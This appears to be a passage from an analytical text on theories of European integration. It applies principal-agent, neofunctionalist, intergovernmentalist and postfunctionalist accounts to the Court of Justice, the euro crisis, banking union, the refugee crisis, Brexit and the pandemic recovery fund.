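Mark Pollack approached the same problem through principal-agent theory, which studies how a principal who delegates a task can control the agent who performs it. He expected governments' control to vary, because an agent's freedom depends on how much the principals know, how far they disagree with one another, and how many of them have to agree before they can act. All three factors give the Court a high degree of freedom.

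| Means of control | What governments can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Submit arguments in cases that concern them | The wider use of a ruling may appear only years later |
| Overriding a ruling on an ordinary law | Pass a new law | The Commission has to propose it, and a large majority has to agree |
| Overriding a ruling on the treaty | Amend the treaty | Every government has to agree and every country has to ratify |
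| Punishing judges | Refuse to nominate a judge for another six-year term | Votes are secret, and each government nominates only one judge |
| Disobeying | Leave the ruling unapplied | National courts may enforce it, and since 1993 the Court can impose fines |

The voting rule strongly affects how far the Court can go without being overruled. In the earlier example, seven governments have ideal pollution standards running from 10 to 70. Suppose they passed a law at 40, and the Court now interprets it more strictly. If five votes can change the law, the Court can go as far as 50, because five governments would prefer 50 to any higher standard. If all seven have to agree, the Court can go to 70, because the strictest government will veto any reduction. In practice, even five governments might be unable to reverse a ruling above 50, since they would need the Commission to propose the change.

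Karen Alter, a political scientist who studies international courts, objected in 2008 that judges are better understood as trustees than as agents. Governments choose them for their independence and professional reputation, so threats to their jobs may have little effect. Her argument seems right about reappointment. But even if judges are trustees, they can still worry that governments will ignore their rulings, and governments can still rewrite the law.

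### The Barber ruling

Governments did act together after a pensions case. Douglas Barber lost his job at the British insurer Guardian Royal Exchange at 52. The company's scheme would have given a woman of that age an immediate pension, but a man had to be 55. In May 1990 the Court held that company pensions counted as pay under Article 119, so the pension ages had to be the same for men and women.

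The Court said that the ruling should not apply to the past, but it was unclear whether someone who retired in 1991 could claim an equal pension for a whole career or only for work done after the judgment. The first reading could have cost up to £40 billion in Britain and DM35 billion in Germany. Employers and pension funds lobbied hard against it. At Maastricht all twelve governments agreed to a protocol that limited equal benefits to work done after the judgment, except for people who had already begun a claim. The Court adopted the same limit in October 1993, shortly before the protocol took effect.

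This is a clear case of governments controlling the Court. They saw the problem, agreed on a remedy and got the Court to accept it. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the possible cost was enormous and easy to calculate, no government gained from the expensive reading, and a treaty conference was already under way. Pierson expected such responses to be rare. The governments also kept the main principle that company pensions were pay, and schemes had to treat men and women equally from then on. In 1994 the Court read the protocol narrowly, ruling that it did not limit the rights of workers whom employers had kept out of pension schemes altogether.

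Whether the protocol counts as reversing the Court depends on how an override is defined. *Political and constitutional overrides* attributes much of the scholarly disagreement about overrides to the lack of a common definition. The protocol chose between possible readings of a ruling, which falls short of overturning it.

Governments can also take precautions before they delegate. At Maastricht they kept the Court out of foreign policy and most of home affairs. Later they coordinated employment and social policy largely through non-binding guidelines, though they had accepted binding rules on money and budgets. *Beyond the Community Method* uses Pierson's theory to examine this difference. Governments may have chosen guidelines partly because of their experience with the Court, since guidelines give judges little to enforce.

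### Do rulings follow governments' wishes?

Individual cases can support either side, so scholars have also counted references to the Court. In 1998 Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell published an analysis of nearly 3,000 preliminary references made between 1961 and 1995. They expected cross-border trade to produce disputes, which would lead to references, and the resulting rulings to remove barriers and encourage more trade. National courts did refer more questions in countries that traded more with other members, and references increased as trade grew.

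The findings fit neofunctionalism, but they are not strong evidence against intergovernmentalism. Trade and litigation both grew for decades, but so did the amount of European law that could be litigated. More importantly, the number of references measures how much people used the Court, not whether it ruled against governments' wishes. An intergovernmentalist would also expect traders to use a court that governments had set up to protect trade.

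In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) used the Court's rulings to test whether judges respond to governments' positions. They divided the Court's decisions from 1987 to 1997 into more than 3,000 separate points of law. For each one, they recorded which side won and which governments had submitted written arguments for either side, giving more weight to governments with more Council votes. If judges fear that governments will disobey a ruling or pass a law to reverse it, they should lean toward the side with more support. The study found that judges did so, and that the effect was substantial.

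A government's brief might also succeed because it is legally sound. To allow for this, the study took account of the opinion of the Advocate General, an independent adviser who recommends a decision to the Court. This helps, but an Advocate General may be as sensitive to politics as the judges are.

Stone Sweet and Brunell reanalysed the data in 2012 and rejected the conclusion. They argued that governments almost never had enough votes to reverse a ruling, so the threat to do so was not credible, and that disobedience strengthens the Court because it leads to more cases. They argued that neofunctionalism beat intergovernmentalism "in a landslide". Carrubba and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration* (2012) that their critics had misunderstood the theory and that the data did not support the neofunctionalist claims either.

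The critics are right that voting rules matter, but judges cannot know in advance which governments would join an attempt to reverse a ruling, so they might be cautious even when the attempt would probably fail. Researchers could examine this by comparing rulings that ministers could reverse by majority vote with those that only a new treaty could reverse. If fear of reversal matters, governments' positions should influence rulings more in the first group, though the quality of their legal arguments need not differ between the groups. All of these tests also miss cases that nobody brought because the likely answer was obvious.

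### Did the Court serve powerful states?

In 1993, Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli gave the main neofunctionalist account of the Court. In their view, judges, lawyers, professors and litigants advanced integration because it gave them work, influence or money, and few needed to care about European unity. The technical language of law protected them, since a politician who objected to a ruling seemed to attack the law itself. Haas had expected interest groups to behave similarly, though he had paid little attention to courts.

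Geoffrey Garrett argued that the Court had served governments, especially powerful ones. In his account, governments needed a court to apply an incomplete agreement and expose cheating, and the Court depended on their support. According to *Dialectical functionalism* (1995), Garrett found that the single-market rules mainly met Germany's demands and, to a lesser extent, France's. On this view, Germany could accept losing the Cassis case because its exporters would gain from the same principle abroad.

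Garrett's claim that the Court served German interests is a reasonable account of Cassis. It works less well for 1963, when Germany told the Court not to create direct effect, or for equal pay, which Germany had resisted in the treaty negotiations. Garrett could answer that governments sometimes misjudge their interests, or that Germany valued the whole legal system more than any one case. But if wins and losses are both taken as evidence that the Court served Germany, no ruling could count against the theory. Pierson cites Garrett's exchange with Burley and Mattli as an example of this problem.

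Moravcsik's defence is broader. Kleine and Pollack summarise it as the claim that governments were almost always in full control. In his 1998 book he argued that they had foreseen and wanted most of the important consequences of integration. The Court's early rulings are an exception, as he had conceded in 1993, adding that not all governments would have agreed to the resulting system even then. The version of the theory he set out in 2018 allows for unintended consequences, so these rulings damage it less.

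The claim that governments wanted the results is better supported than the claim that they foresaw them. Every country that joined after 1964 did so with direct effect and supremacy already established. Governments accepted mutual recognition as a basis for the single market. At Maastricht they restricted the Court in new fields but also gave it the power to fine members that disobeyed it, and in 1997 they extended the equal pay article to work of equal value. Governments that simply regretted the Court would be unlikely to have done these things. However, new members had to accept the whole legal order or stay out, and forty years of equal pay law may have changed what governments wanted.

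Britain eventually rejected the Court's authority by leaving the EU. *Court of Justice of the European Union and Crisis in the EU* reports that campaigners for leaving attacked "meddling European courts" in the 2016 referendum. Britain could not have removed the Court's authority while remaining a member unless the other members agreed. Even after leaving, it had to accept that the Court would have the final say on the EU rules that still apply in Northern Ireland.

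## The euro crisis

At Maastricht, governments agreed on a common currency but kept their own budgets, debts and banks. This arrangement began to fail in 2010, and for several years it seemed likely that Greece, and perhaps others, would leave the euro, but none did. By 2014 the euro countries had set up a permanent rescue fund, accepted closer checks on their budgets, and handed supervision of their largest banks to the European Central Bank. Both theories can claim to explain the episode, because governments bargained over most of these steps, but the problem they were trying to solve came largely from their own earlier agreement.

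### One currency and many treasuries

The European Central Bank sets a single interest rate for every euro country. In the 2000s this rate was too low for Spain and Ireland, where prices were rising faster than in Germany and cheap credit fed a property boom. The Barcelona research centre CIDOB (2024) also blames poor national supervision of banks for the build-up of private debt in Spain, Ireland, Greece, Portugal and Cyprus.

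Banks lent freely across borders, but a bank in trouble still depended on its home government. When losses on American mortgages reached Europe in 2008, governments that rescued their banks took over private losses. Ireland guaranteed nearly all its banks' debts that year, and in 2010 the cost of rescuing them pushed its deficit to about 30 per cent of GDP.

Greece was different, because its government had borrowed too much and misreported the figures. In October 2009 a new government announced that the year's deficit would exceed 12 per cent of GDP, more than three times what its predecessor had reported that spring.

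Government overspending does not explain the whole crisis. *Failing forward in Economic and Monetary Union* (Howarth and Quaglia, 2021) puts Spain's government debt in 2009 at 53 per cent of GDP, compared with 73 per cent for Germany. Yet investors came to demand much higher interest from Spain. A country with its own currency can devalue, and its central bank can buy government bonds as a last resort. Spain could do neither. The treaty prohibited the European Central Bank from financing governments directly, and under its no-bailout clause members were not liable for one another's debts.

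Fear of default could therefore help cause a default. If a government has debts equal to its annual GDP and has to pay 7 per cent interest instead of 4, the extra cost rises to 3 per cent of GDP a year as it replaces old bonds with new ones. That makes default more likely, so investors ask for still higher interest.

Banks made this worse because they held many of their own government's bonds. When the bonds lost value, the banks weakened and needed more support, which damaged the government's credit further. The main safeguard against this was a rule limiting deficits to 3 per cent of GDP, but ministers had declined to enforce it against France and Germany in 2003.

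### The rescue measures

By the spring of 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at an interest rate it could afford. Euro governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, agreed to lend to it instead. A week later they had to prepare in case other countries needed help too.

| Date | Measure | Size or main terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Loans to Greece | €80 billion from euro countries and €30 billion from the IMF |
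| May 2010 | Two temporary rescue funds | €440 billion with euro countries' guarantees and €60 billion with the EU budget as security |
| May 2010 | The central bank starts buying troubled governments' bonds | About €220 billion at its peak |
| December 2011 | New budget laws, the "six-pack" | A fine that the Commission recommends stands unless a large majority of ministers rejects it |
| December 2011 and February 2012 | Three-year central bank loans to banks | About €1 trillion |
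| March 2012 | Fiscal Compact | 25 of 27 governments promise national laws that keep budgets close to balance |
| September 2012 | The central bank's bond-buying pledge | No limit set in advance |
| October 2012 | European Stability Mechanism, a permanent rescue fund | Up to €500 billion in loans |
| November 2014 | The central bank starts supervising the largest banks | About 120 banking groups |
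| January 2016 | Common fund for closing failing banks | A planned €55 billion, which banks pay in over eight years |

Ireland borrowed from the temporary funds in 2010 and Portugal in 2011. Borrowers had to cut spending, raise taxes and change their labour markets, under the supervision of the Commission, the central bank and the IMF. In 2012 private investors in Greek bonds accepted losses of more than half the face value. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum in July 2015, and within days their government accepted similar ones in return for a third set of loans.

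### A game of chicken

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig gave the main liberal intergovernmentalist account of these negotiations in 2015. He compared them to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. All the euro governments preferred a rescue to a break-up, but they disagreed over who should pay for it. Northern governments wanted the debtor countries to bear the cost through austerity, while southern governments wanted the north to pay more, for example through common debt.

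The payoffs below are invented to show how such a game works. The first number in each cell is the creditor countries' payoff, and the second is the debtor countries'.

| | Debtors give way | Debtors hold out |
|---|---|---|
| **Creditors give way** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Creditors hold out** | 4, 2 | 0, −8 |

If both sides give way, they share the cost. If only one gives way, it pays most of the cost but is still better off than if the euro collapses. Each side therefore prefers to hold out while the other gives way, and the game has two stable outcomes, each with a different side giving way.

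The more likely outcome depends on how much each side fears a collapse. Let p be the chance, in the creditors' judgement, that the debtors will give way. Holding out is worth 4p to the creditors, and giving way is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding out is better if p is above 2/3. Let q be the chance, in the debtors' judgement, that the creditors will give way. Holding out is worth 4q − 8(1 − q) to the debtors, which is better than giving way only if q is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Debtors with this much to lose should give way unless they are almost certain that the creditors will.

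In May 2010 Greece was weeks from default and had nobody else to borrow from. A break-up of the euro would also have hurt Germany, through losses at its banks and a more expensive currency, but investors were moving money into German bonds and it could wait. The terms mostly followed German preferences. Debtors got loans rather than grants, under strict conditions, and the euro countries issued no common bonds. The permanent rescue fund normally lends only if every euro country agrees, and even under its emergency procedure Germany, France or Italy can block a loan alone.

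*A Liberal Intergovernmental Approach to the Establishment of the European Stability Mechanism* (Hosli and Pan, 2019) finds that Moravcsik's three stages fit the creation of this fund well, but argues that the model needs some additions. Donnelly's *Power Politics, Banking Union and EMU* describes German behaviour as coercion. The debtors accepted the terms and paid less interest than private investors were demanding, but a government that expects to run out of money within weeks is hardly free to refuse.

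Newspapers reported that President Nicolas Sarkozy threatened in May 2010 to take France out of the euro if Germany would not help Greece, and that Chancellor Angela Merkel raised the possibility of a German exit that autumn. The economists Fred Bergsten and Jacob Kirkegaard argued that such threats would end in a deal because every policymaker knew that a collapse would be disastrous. The American Prospect (2012) objected that shared fear of a disaster does not prevent it. In a game of chicken, each side exploits the other's fear, and either may misjudge how far the other will go.

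Drivers in a game of chicken lose nothing until they crash, but in the euro crisis each month of delay raised unemployment and the eventual financial cost. The crisis may have been closer to a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer until one gives up. Germany would probably win that game too, since it could wait longer, but a war of attrition better explains why governments took more than two years to reach agreements they could have made sooner.

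### Why governments wanted to keep the euro

The game of chicken assumes a shared wish to save the euro, which neofunctionalists try to explain. Niemann and Ioannou (2015), in *European economic integration in times of crisis*, argue that the euro had become too expensive to abandon, because states and firms had paid to adopt it (the sunk costs that Pierson emphasised) and banks had then lent across borders as if it were permanent.

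Niemann and Ioannou also argue that leaders came to find the functional case for further integration compelling, as later versions of the theory require. Delors's committee had pointed out in 1989 that a common currency would need closer budget coordination, but few politicians repeated this until the crisis. Then Merkel said that a renewed monetary union needed a common fiscal policy, and George Osborne, the British finance minister, called banking union necessary for a stable euro. Osborne's agreement is better evidence than the Commission's, since his government did not want to join a banking union. Still, politicians may use such arguments to justify what they have already decided.

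Organised interests lobbied during the crisis. In 2011, 51 leading French and German business figures ran a newspaper campaign for further aid to indebted countries. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called for stricter and more automatic budget penalties before the Commission did, and got much of what it wanted in the six-pack. Niemann and Ioannou acknowledge that there is no evidence that the Commission acted because of this lobbying.

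They think financial markets mattered more. During the negotiations on the first rescue funds, the president of Cyprus asked for a few days to consider, and Merkel refused because leaders had to decide before the markets reopened. Investors clearly forced governments to hurry. But Niemann and Ioannou stretch the term when they call this political spillover, though they admit that others may disagree. Haas meant groups that learn to look to common institutions for what they want, whereas most bondholders were trying to avoid losses.

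Niemann and Ioannou also concede that neofunctionalism cannot explain why governments stopped short of a common budget. The functional case for one was at least as strong as the case for common bank supervision. Intergovernmentalists have the simple answer that creditor governments did not want to pay for it.

Schimmelfennig has favoured each theory at different times. Schimmelfennig (2012), in *Zwischen Neo- und Postfunktionalismus*, argued that bargaining best explained the euro's original design and that spillover drove the response to the crisis. In work after his 2015 article, he compared the euro crisis with the later crisis over border controls and again found neofunctionalism more convincing. Governments disagreed about sharing the burden in both crises, but the results of earlier integration pushed them toward further integration only in the euro crisis. His positions are easier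 to reconcile than they look, because the cost of leaving explains why governments saved the euro, while their unequal need for a deal explains who paid.

### Failing forward

Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016), in *Failing Forward*, combine the two theories to describe a cycle of reform and crisis. Governments that want different things agree on an incomplete reform. Its gaps contribute to a crisis, and governments respond with another incomplete reform that deepens integration. Intergovernmentalism explains why each reform has gaps, and neofunctionalism explains why the gaps lead to more integration.

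Banking went through a full cycle of incomplete integration, crisis and reform between 2008 and 2014. Governments at Maastricht had left each country to supervise and rescue its own banks, even though the single market allowed those banks to operate across borders. After the losses of 2008, governments turned some advisory committees into European authorities with more power over the rules. But national supervisors remained in charge of the banks, and there was no common money for rescuing them.

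In December 2011 the central bank began offering its three-year loans, and Spanish and Italian banks used much of the money to buy their own governments' bonds. This calmed investors for a few months, but as *Failing forward* (Jones, Kelemen and Meunier, 2021) points out, it also tied the banks and their governments more closely together. In May 2012 the Spanish lender Bankia needed a huge rescue, and investors began to doubt the Spanish state as well.

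At a summit that June, Spain and Italy wanted the permanent rescue fund to put money directly into weak banks, so that bank rescues would not add to government debt. Germany would not share the risks of banks that other countries supervised. The leaders agreed that the fund could help banks directly once a common supervisor was in place. The central bank became that supervisor in November 2014.

The fund never used this power. When Cyprus's two largest banks failed in March 2013, euro governments refused to consider it. Their first plan would have taken money even from small depositors, and the Cypriot parliament rejected it. The second spared deposits of up to €100,000, but larger depositors lost heavily, and Cyprus restricted transfers of money abroad for two years. Money in a Cypriot bank was less safe than money in a German one. Governments then agreed on a common procedure and fund for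 closing failing banks, and in November 2015 the Commission proposed common deposit insurance. Germany's refusal to share risk in 2012 explains what the reform left out, and governments turned to negotiating those omissions next.

Jones and his co-authors say that governments settle for the lowest common denominator. Howarth and Quaglia accept the cycle but reject this description. They seem right, because the lowest common denominator in 2010 would probably have been no rescue fund at all. Moravcsik himself had dropped the idea by 1998. The theory that Jones and his co-authors propose doesn't need it, since any compromise that leaves out what one side refuses to accept may have gaps.

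### New intergovernmentalism

Christopher Bickerton, Dermot Hodson and Uwe Puetter think that the crisis shows a change in the kind of integration governments choose. In their view, governments since Maastricht have wanted more integration but have resisted giving more power to the established supranational institutions, mainly the Commission and the Court. They put forward six hypotheses in 2015:

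- governments reach decisions mainly through discussion and consensus;
- supranational institutions do not always seek closer union;
- governments that delegate prefer to create new specialised bodies;
- governments' difficulty in representing their own voters affects integration directly;
- the line between high and low politics has blurred;
- the Union is in a lasting state of imbalance.

Several events of the crisis fit the intergovernmentalist account. Heads of government made the main decisions in the European Council and in separate meetings of the euro countries. Merkel praised this way of working as a "Union method" in a 2010 speech in Bruges. The governments created the permanent rescue fund by a treaty of their own, as Luiss LEAP's *Should the eurozone be less intergovernmental* (2022) notes, and did the same for the Fiscal Compact after Britain refused to change the EU treaties.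 The Commission and the European Parliament had only marginal roles in negotiating the two agreements. A new board, separate from the Commission, prepares the closure of failing banks.

Other events fit the theory badly. Hodson acknowledges in *The New Intergovernmentalism and the Euro Crisis* that some see the crisis as a difficult case, because governments bargained hard and gave new roles to the Commission and the central bank. The 2015 talks with Greece are certainly difficult to describe as consensus-seeking. The six-pack also gave the Commission much more formal power over national budgets, but the Commission has used it cautiously. Its 2016 recommendation not to fine Spain or Portugal, though both had missed their deficit targets, supports the second hypothesis.

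Schimmelfennig questioned whether the thesis was either new or coherent. The doubt about novelty is reasonable, because national leaders had created the European Monetary System largely without the Commission, and governments have always been reluctant to delegate in the fields they consider most sensitive. More of those fields were on the agenda after 1992, so governments may have applied an old preference to new subjects. As for coherence, the six hypotheses do not follow from one account of what governments want. Governments could decide by consensus and still delegate to the Commission, for example, so confirming one hypothesis does little to support the others. The thesis describes how leaders handled the crisis better than it explains why they integrated further.

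### The central bank's power

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, told investors in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced that it could buy a government's bonds without a fixed limit if that government accepted a programme from the rescue fund. Interest rates on Spanish and Italian debt fell sharply, although the bank has never bought a bond under this scheme. None of the governments' summits had calmed investors for so long. No government voted on the pledge. Jens Weidmann, head of Germany's Bundesbank, opposed it but was outvoted in the bank's council.

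Moravcsik's theory explains the European Central Bank's independence better than it explains how the bank used that independence. Germany had wanted a bank that indebted governments could not pressure into helping them, but the bank chose to help them despite the Bundesbank's objection. In Pierson's terms, this is a large control gap. Closing the gap would have required a new treaty, which Spain and Italy would not have signed.

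Governments still had some influence. Merkel publicly supported Draghi's pledge, and the bank's condition protected the creditor countries, which had to approve a rescue programme before the bank would buy a country's bonds. Draghi also waited before making the pledge. In December 2011 he asked governments for a "fiscal compact" and hinted that other measures could follow, and he gave his London speech four weeks after leaders had agreed on common bank supervision. He may have been waiting for the creditors' permission, or using the bank's money to get reforms out of governments. The bank's treatment of Ireland shows that it was capable of using its money this way. In November 2010 Jean-Claude Trichet, Draghi's predecessor, wrote to the Irish finance minister that emergency lending to Irish banks would continue only if Ireland asked for a rescue, which it did two days later.

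The bank could also affect integration by doing less. Niemann and Ioannou cite the Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe, who argued in 2011 that its reluctance to support governments had forced them to create the rescue funds. Howarth and Quaglia argue that its later bond purchases, by contrast, kept the euro stable and so made it less urgent for governments to agree on anything larger. If both are right, the bank influenced when governments reformed, even where it had no say over the terms. Howarth and Quaglia, who had no connection to a central bank, consider its role important, as does Ioannou, who was a central bank economist and so might have overrated it.

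This is better evidence for cultivated spillover than anything the Commission did in the crisis, though the spillover is of an unusual kind. Haas expected officials to succeed by mediating and linking issues, whereas the central bank could create money or withhold it. Bickerton and his co-authors count the bank among the new specialised bodies, partly because the heads of national central banks sit on its council. Yet the 2012 pledge showed that it is supranational in the usual sense. Classing it with the new bodies protects their claim about delegation but hides how much power governments had given away.

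### Deposit insurance as a test

Failing forward is hard to falsify because any crisis can be taken afterwards as evidence that the previous reform was incomplete. Jones and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard of completeness, and say that what matters is whether decision-makers come to see a gap. A fair test therefore needs a list of gaps that people identified before a crisis. Such a list is possible for the euro, because many economists and officials warned in the 1990s about a currency without a common budget.

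The 2021 article also narrows the claim. The cycle should occur mainly when a crisis affects many countries, is unfamiliar and threatens the survival of existing arrangements, and when the Union already has some powers in the field and going back would be costly. If all these conditions held and governments still returned to national solutions, or closed the known gaps in a single reform, the theory would have failed. But Jones and his co-authors say that failing forward is only one pattern among several, and the volume they introduce includes studies of "failing outward", "failing backward" and "failing to fail forward". This list of patterns has the same weakness as Schmitter's list of alternatives to spillover.

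The theory also does not predict where the cycle ends. In 2016 its proponents warned that repeated crises were eroding public support and could make the process unsustainable. By 2021 they acknowledged that support for the Union and the euro had recovered. Completion does not look close, but neither does collapse, since Croatia adopted the euro in 2023 and Bulgaria in 2026.

Deposit insurance is the clearest remaining gap in the banking union. Each country guarantees deposits of up to €100,000 through its own scheme, which could run short of money if several of its banks failed together. Governments never adopted the Commission's 2015 proposal to share this risk. In April 2026 the European Central Bank's Governing Council asked for concrete steps and a timetable (Cyprus Mail, *Banking union progress key to competitiveness ECB says*, 2026). The Austrian supervisor Helmut Ettl also described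 how far Europe remained from a fully integrated banking market (Ettl, *From achievements to next steps*, 2026).

In July the Commission decided to replace its old deposit insurance proposal with a new one. The European Commission's *Strengthening EU banking sector* (2026) links the new proposal to a reform that would let banks move capital and cash more freely between countries. A country that hosts foreign banks may fear that these banks will move money out when it is most needed, and common protection for depositors could make that risk easier to accept. According to Arthur Cox's *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector*, the new scheme would help national schemes that run short of cash and keep the failure of a cross-border bank from falling too heavily on one country. That sounds more modest than full sharing of losses. The proposal is due in the first quarter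 of 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *EBA backs European deposit insurance push as banking union advances* (2026).

The eleven years without agreement fit failing forward, which predicts that governments act only under severe pressure. ECB Banking Supervision's *Feedback on the European Parliament’s resolution on Banking Union* (2026) describes the banks as resilient, so there is little pressure now. But liberal intergovernmentalists would expect the same delay, since countries with strong banks have little reason to insure the others. If governments adopted a full scheme while the banks were healthy, it would suggest that they can close a known gap without a crisis, contrary to failing forward. If a banking crisis came first, failing forward would predict another partial scheme. Intergovernmentalists would predict much the same, unless the crisis made it cheaper for the stronger countries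 to let the weaker ones leave.

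## Migration, pandemic debt and rearmament since 2015

The shocks that followed the euro crisis had different results. When refugees arrived in large numbers in 2015, several governments reintroduced border controls. During the pandemic, all the member states borrowed together to pay for a recovery fund. They have borrowed together again since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but they still have separate national armies.

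### Quotas, fences and the migration pact

About 1.3 million people applied for asylum in the Union in 2015, twice as many as the year before. Many were Syrians who crossed from Turkey to Greece and travelled north. The Schengen countries had abolished checks at the borders between them, but each still guarded its own stretch of the outer border and decided asylum claims itself. Under the Dublin rules, the first country an asylum seeker entered was normally responsible for the claim. This put most of the burden on Greece and Italy, which stopped registering many arrivals and let them travel on. As Hooghe and Marks recount, Germany suspended the Dublin rules for Syrians in August but restored checks on its Austrian border three weeks later, and other countries began closing their borders too.

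Ministers decided to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers to other member countries. They adopted the larger part of this plan in September 2015 by qualified majority, against the votes of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Ministers usually avoid outvoting a government on something it cares about, because that government may refuse to comply. Hungary took nobody, and neither did Poland, which had voted for the plan but elected a new government a month later. Schimmelfennig's *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis* reports that only an eighth of the planned transfers had taken place by June 2017. The final number was about 35,000, partly because fewer people qualified than planners had expected. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had broken the law, but by then the scheme had expired.

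Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Norway and Sweden restored checks at some of their internal Schengen borders and kept renewing them. Schengen law allowed such checks in an emergency, so these states could suspend open borders without leaving Schengen. In 2024 Germany extended its checks to all its land borders.

The Commission also wanted Frontex, the Union's border agency, to be able to send guards to a member country without that country's consent. Governments refused and agreed instead that if a country failed to protect its part of the outer border, the others could restore border checks with it. A 2019 law expanded Frontex by giving it a standing corps that is due to reach 10,000 officers in 2027. But the officers can still deploy only with the host country's agreement, and they take instructions from its authorities.

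Governments agreed on a permanent way to share responsibility for asylum seekers in the migration pact of 2024, which has applied since June 2026. Hungary and Poland voted against it. Each country must contribute but can choose between accepting asylum seekers, paying €20,000 for each person it does not accept, and sending other help. For the first year, ministers set a target of 21,000 relocations or equivalent help, and €420 million in payments. The pact goes further than anything governments would accept in 2016, but they reached agreement by dropping the compulsory transfers that had divided them.

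### Why the euro crisis went further

The euro and refugee crises began in similar ways. An outside shock exposed gaps in the EU's arrangements, governments quarrelled over how to share the burden, and nationalist parties gained support. But only the euro crisis quickly led to deeper integration. Schimmelfennig's main explanation is that leaving the euro would have been ruinous, whereas governments could protect their borders alone with little harm to themselves.

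He cites a 2011 estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that leaving the euro would cost a weak country 40 to 50 per cent of its annual output in the first year, and a strong one such as Germany 20 to 25 per cent. His most pessimistic estimate for the end of Schengen is 0.2 per cent a year. Nobody could check the UBS figures, but even if they were ten times too high, leaving the euro would still cost far more than ending Schengen.

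These losses changed the bargaining. Suppose that a country away from the main routes would lose 3 units by accepting refugees and 1 unit if border checks returned. It will refuse, even if it is certain that its refusal will bring back the checks. If it would lose 20 units from the collapse of the arrangement, as with the euro, it will accept its share of the burden when collapse is the only alternative. Schimmelfennig calls the refugee negotiations a "Rambo" game, in which one side does best by refusing, no matter what the other does. Even Germany could not get its partners to take many refugees. It turned to Turkey, which agreed in March 2016 to hold migrants back in return for European money.

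The sources of pressure also differed between the euro and migration crises. Spain and Italy could not hold off investors alone, whereas even small Balkan states could build fences against refugees, who could appeal only to the law and to people's consciences. Frontex and the asylum support office had far less money and independence than the European Central Bank.

Schimmelfennig accepts that liberal intergovernmentalism predicts both outcomes correctly, but he prefers neofunctionalism because it also explains why governments wanted to save the euro. However, his version is much narrower than Haas's, since it expects integration to spread only where interdependence and common institutions have passed a critical level. He does not say what that level is, and two cases are not enough to determine it.

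### Postfunctionalism and the British vote

Börzel and Risse (2017), in *From the euro to the Schengen crises*, argue that neither neofunctionalism nor intergovernmentalism can explain the deadlock over refugees, which they attribute to identity politics. In their account, governments could leave much of the handling of the euro crisis to experts, but the refugee crisis raised the question of who belonged in the community.

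Hooghe and Marks propose a modified form of postfunctionalism. They begin, as neofunctionalists do, with a mismatch between existing institutions and problems that cross borders. In their account, what happens next depends on where the issue is debated. Ministers, officials and interest groups who settle it among themselves mostly weigh costs and benefits. Once it enters elections or referendums, parties can win votes, especially from people whose national identity excludes outsiders, by presenting it as a threat to the nation. As a result, nationalist parties grow, mainstream parties start to fear them, and governments find it harder to compromise even when their economies would benefit.

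Britain's departure is the clearest example. David Cameron, the prime minister, promised a referendum to win back voters from the UK Independence Party and quiet rebels in his own party. Britain sent about 43 per cent of its exports to the rest of the Union, and the Remain campaign focused on the economic risks of leaving. But immigration proved decisive, and 52 per cent voted to leave in June 2016.

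The evidence is less clear for the refugee crisis. Schimmelfennig argues that the euro crisis caused about as much public anger, so anger cannot explain why the two crises had different results. But voters angry about paying for Greek debt may accept a technical solution that voters angry about immigration would not.

In 2022, by comparison, ministers unanimously granted Ukrainians temporary protection eight days after Russia invaded, and Poland took in about a million. Börzel (2023), in *European Integration and the War in Ukraine*, attributes this solidarity partly to governments framing the war as a question of international order rather than of borders. This supports the argument about identity, but Poland's interests had also changed, because it was now the country of first arrival and feared Russia too.

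The migration pact is harder for postfunctionalists to explain, because nationalist parties were stronger in 2024 than in 2015. Voters who oppose immigration may not mind common rules meant to keep people out.

### The pandemic recovery fund

In July 2020 the 27 governments agreed to borrow €750 billion together at 2018 prices, with €390 billion for grants and €360 billion for loans. Inflation adjustments later raised the total to €806.9 billion. The Union had borrowed before to lend to governments, but it had never borrowed to give them so much money outright.

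The Commission sells the bonds. Countries repay their own loans, and the EU budget repays the debt behind the grants between 2028 and 2058. Governments agreed that the Union may call on them for up to an extra 0.6 per cent of national income, which reassures investors that it can repay them. Each country is liable in proportion to its income. If one fails to pay, the Commission can temporarily ask the others for more, but they do not take over its debt permanently. Every member state had to ratify this arrangement.

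Neofunctionalists can explain why governments needed a common response to the pandemic. The Commission had relaxed its limits on subsidies so that governments could rescue their firms, and Germany accounted for about half of the aid approved in the first months. Firms elsewhere had to compete with subsidised German rivals in the single market. Italy could not devalue, and its borrowing costs rose until the European Central Bank announced €750 billion of bond purchases in March 2020. On 5 May Germany's constitutional court refused to follow the Court of Justice's ruling on an earlier round of purchases, which made it riskier to rely on the bank again.

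Intergovernmentalists can point to the negotiations that followed. On 18 May Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed €500 billion in grants. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted loans instead. In July, after four days of talks, they got the grants cut by €110 billion and won larger rebates on their budget contributions. Hungary and Poland then blocked the package because of a new rule that tied EU money to the rule of law. Other governments began discussing a fund without them, and the two gave way in December, after leaders promised that the Commission would not use the rule until the Court had examined it. These results fit Moravcsik's bargaining model well, because the governments that needed the fund least won concessions, and the threat of exclusion weakened Hungary and Poland, which would have lost money.

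The bargaining model does not explain why Germany proposed grants after resisting common debt throughout the euro crisis. German industry depended on customers and suppliers in Italy and Spain, an economic interest of the kind Moravcsik expects, though the single market had helped to create it. The grants were also easier to defend to voters because nobody could blame the recipients for the virus. Market pressure was probably less important than in 2012, since the central bank had calmed investors well before the leaders met.

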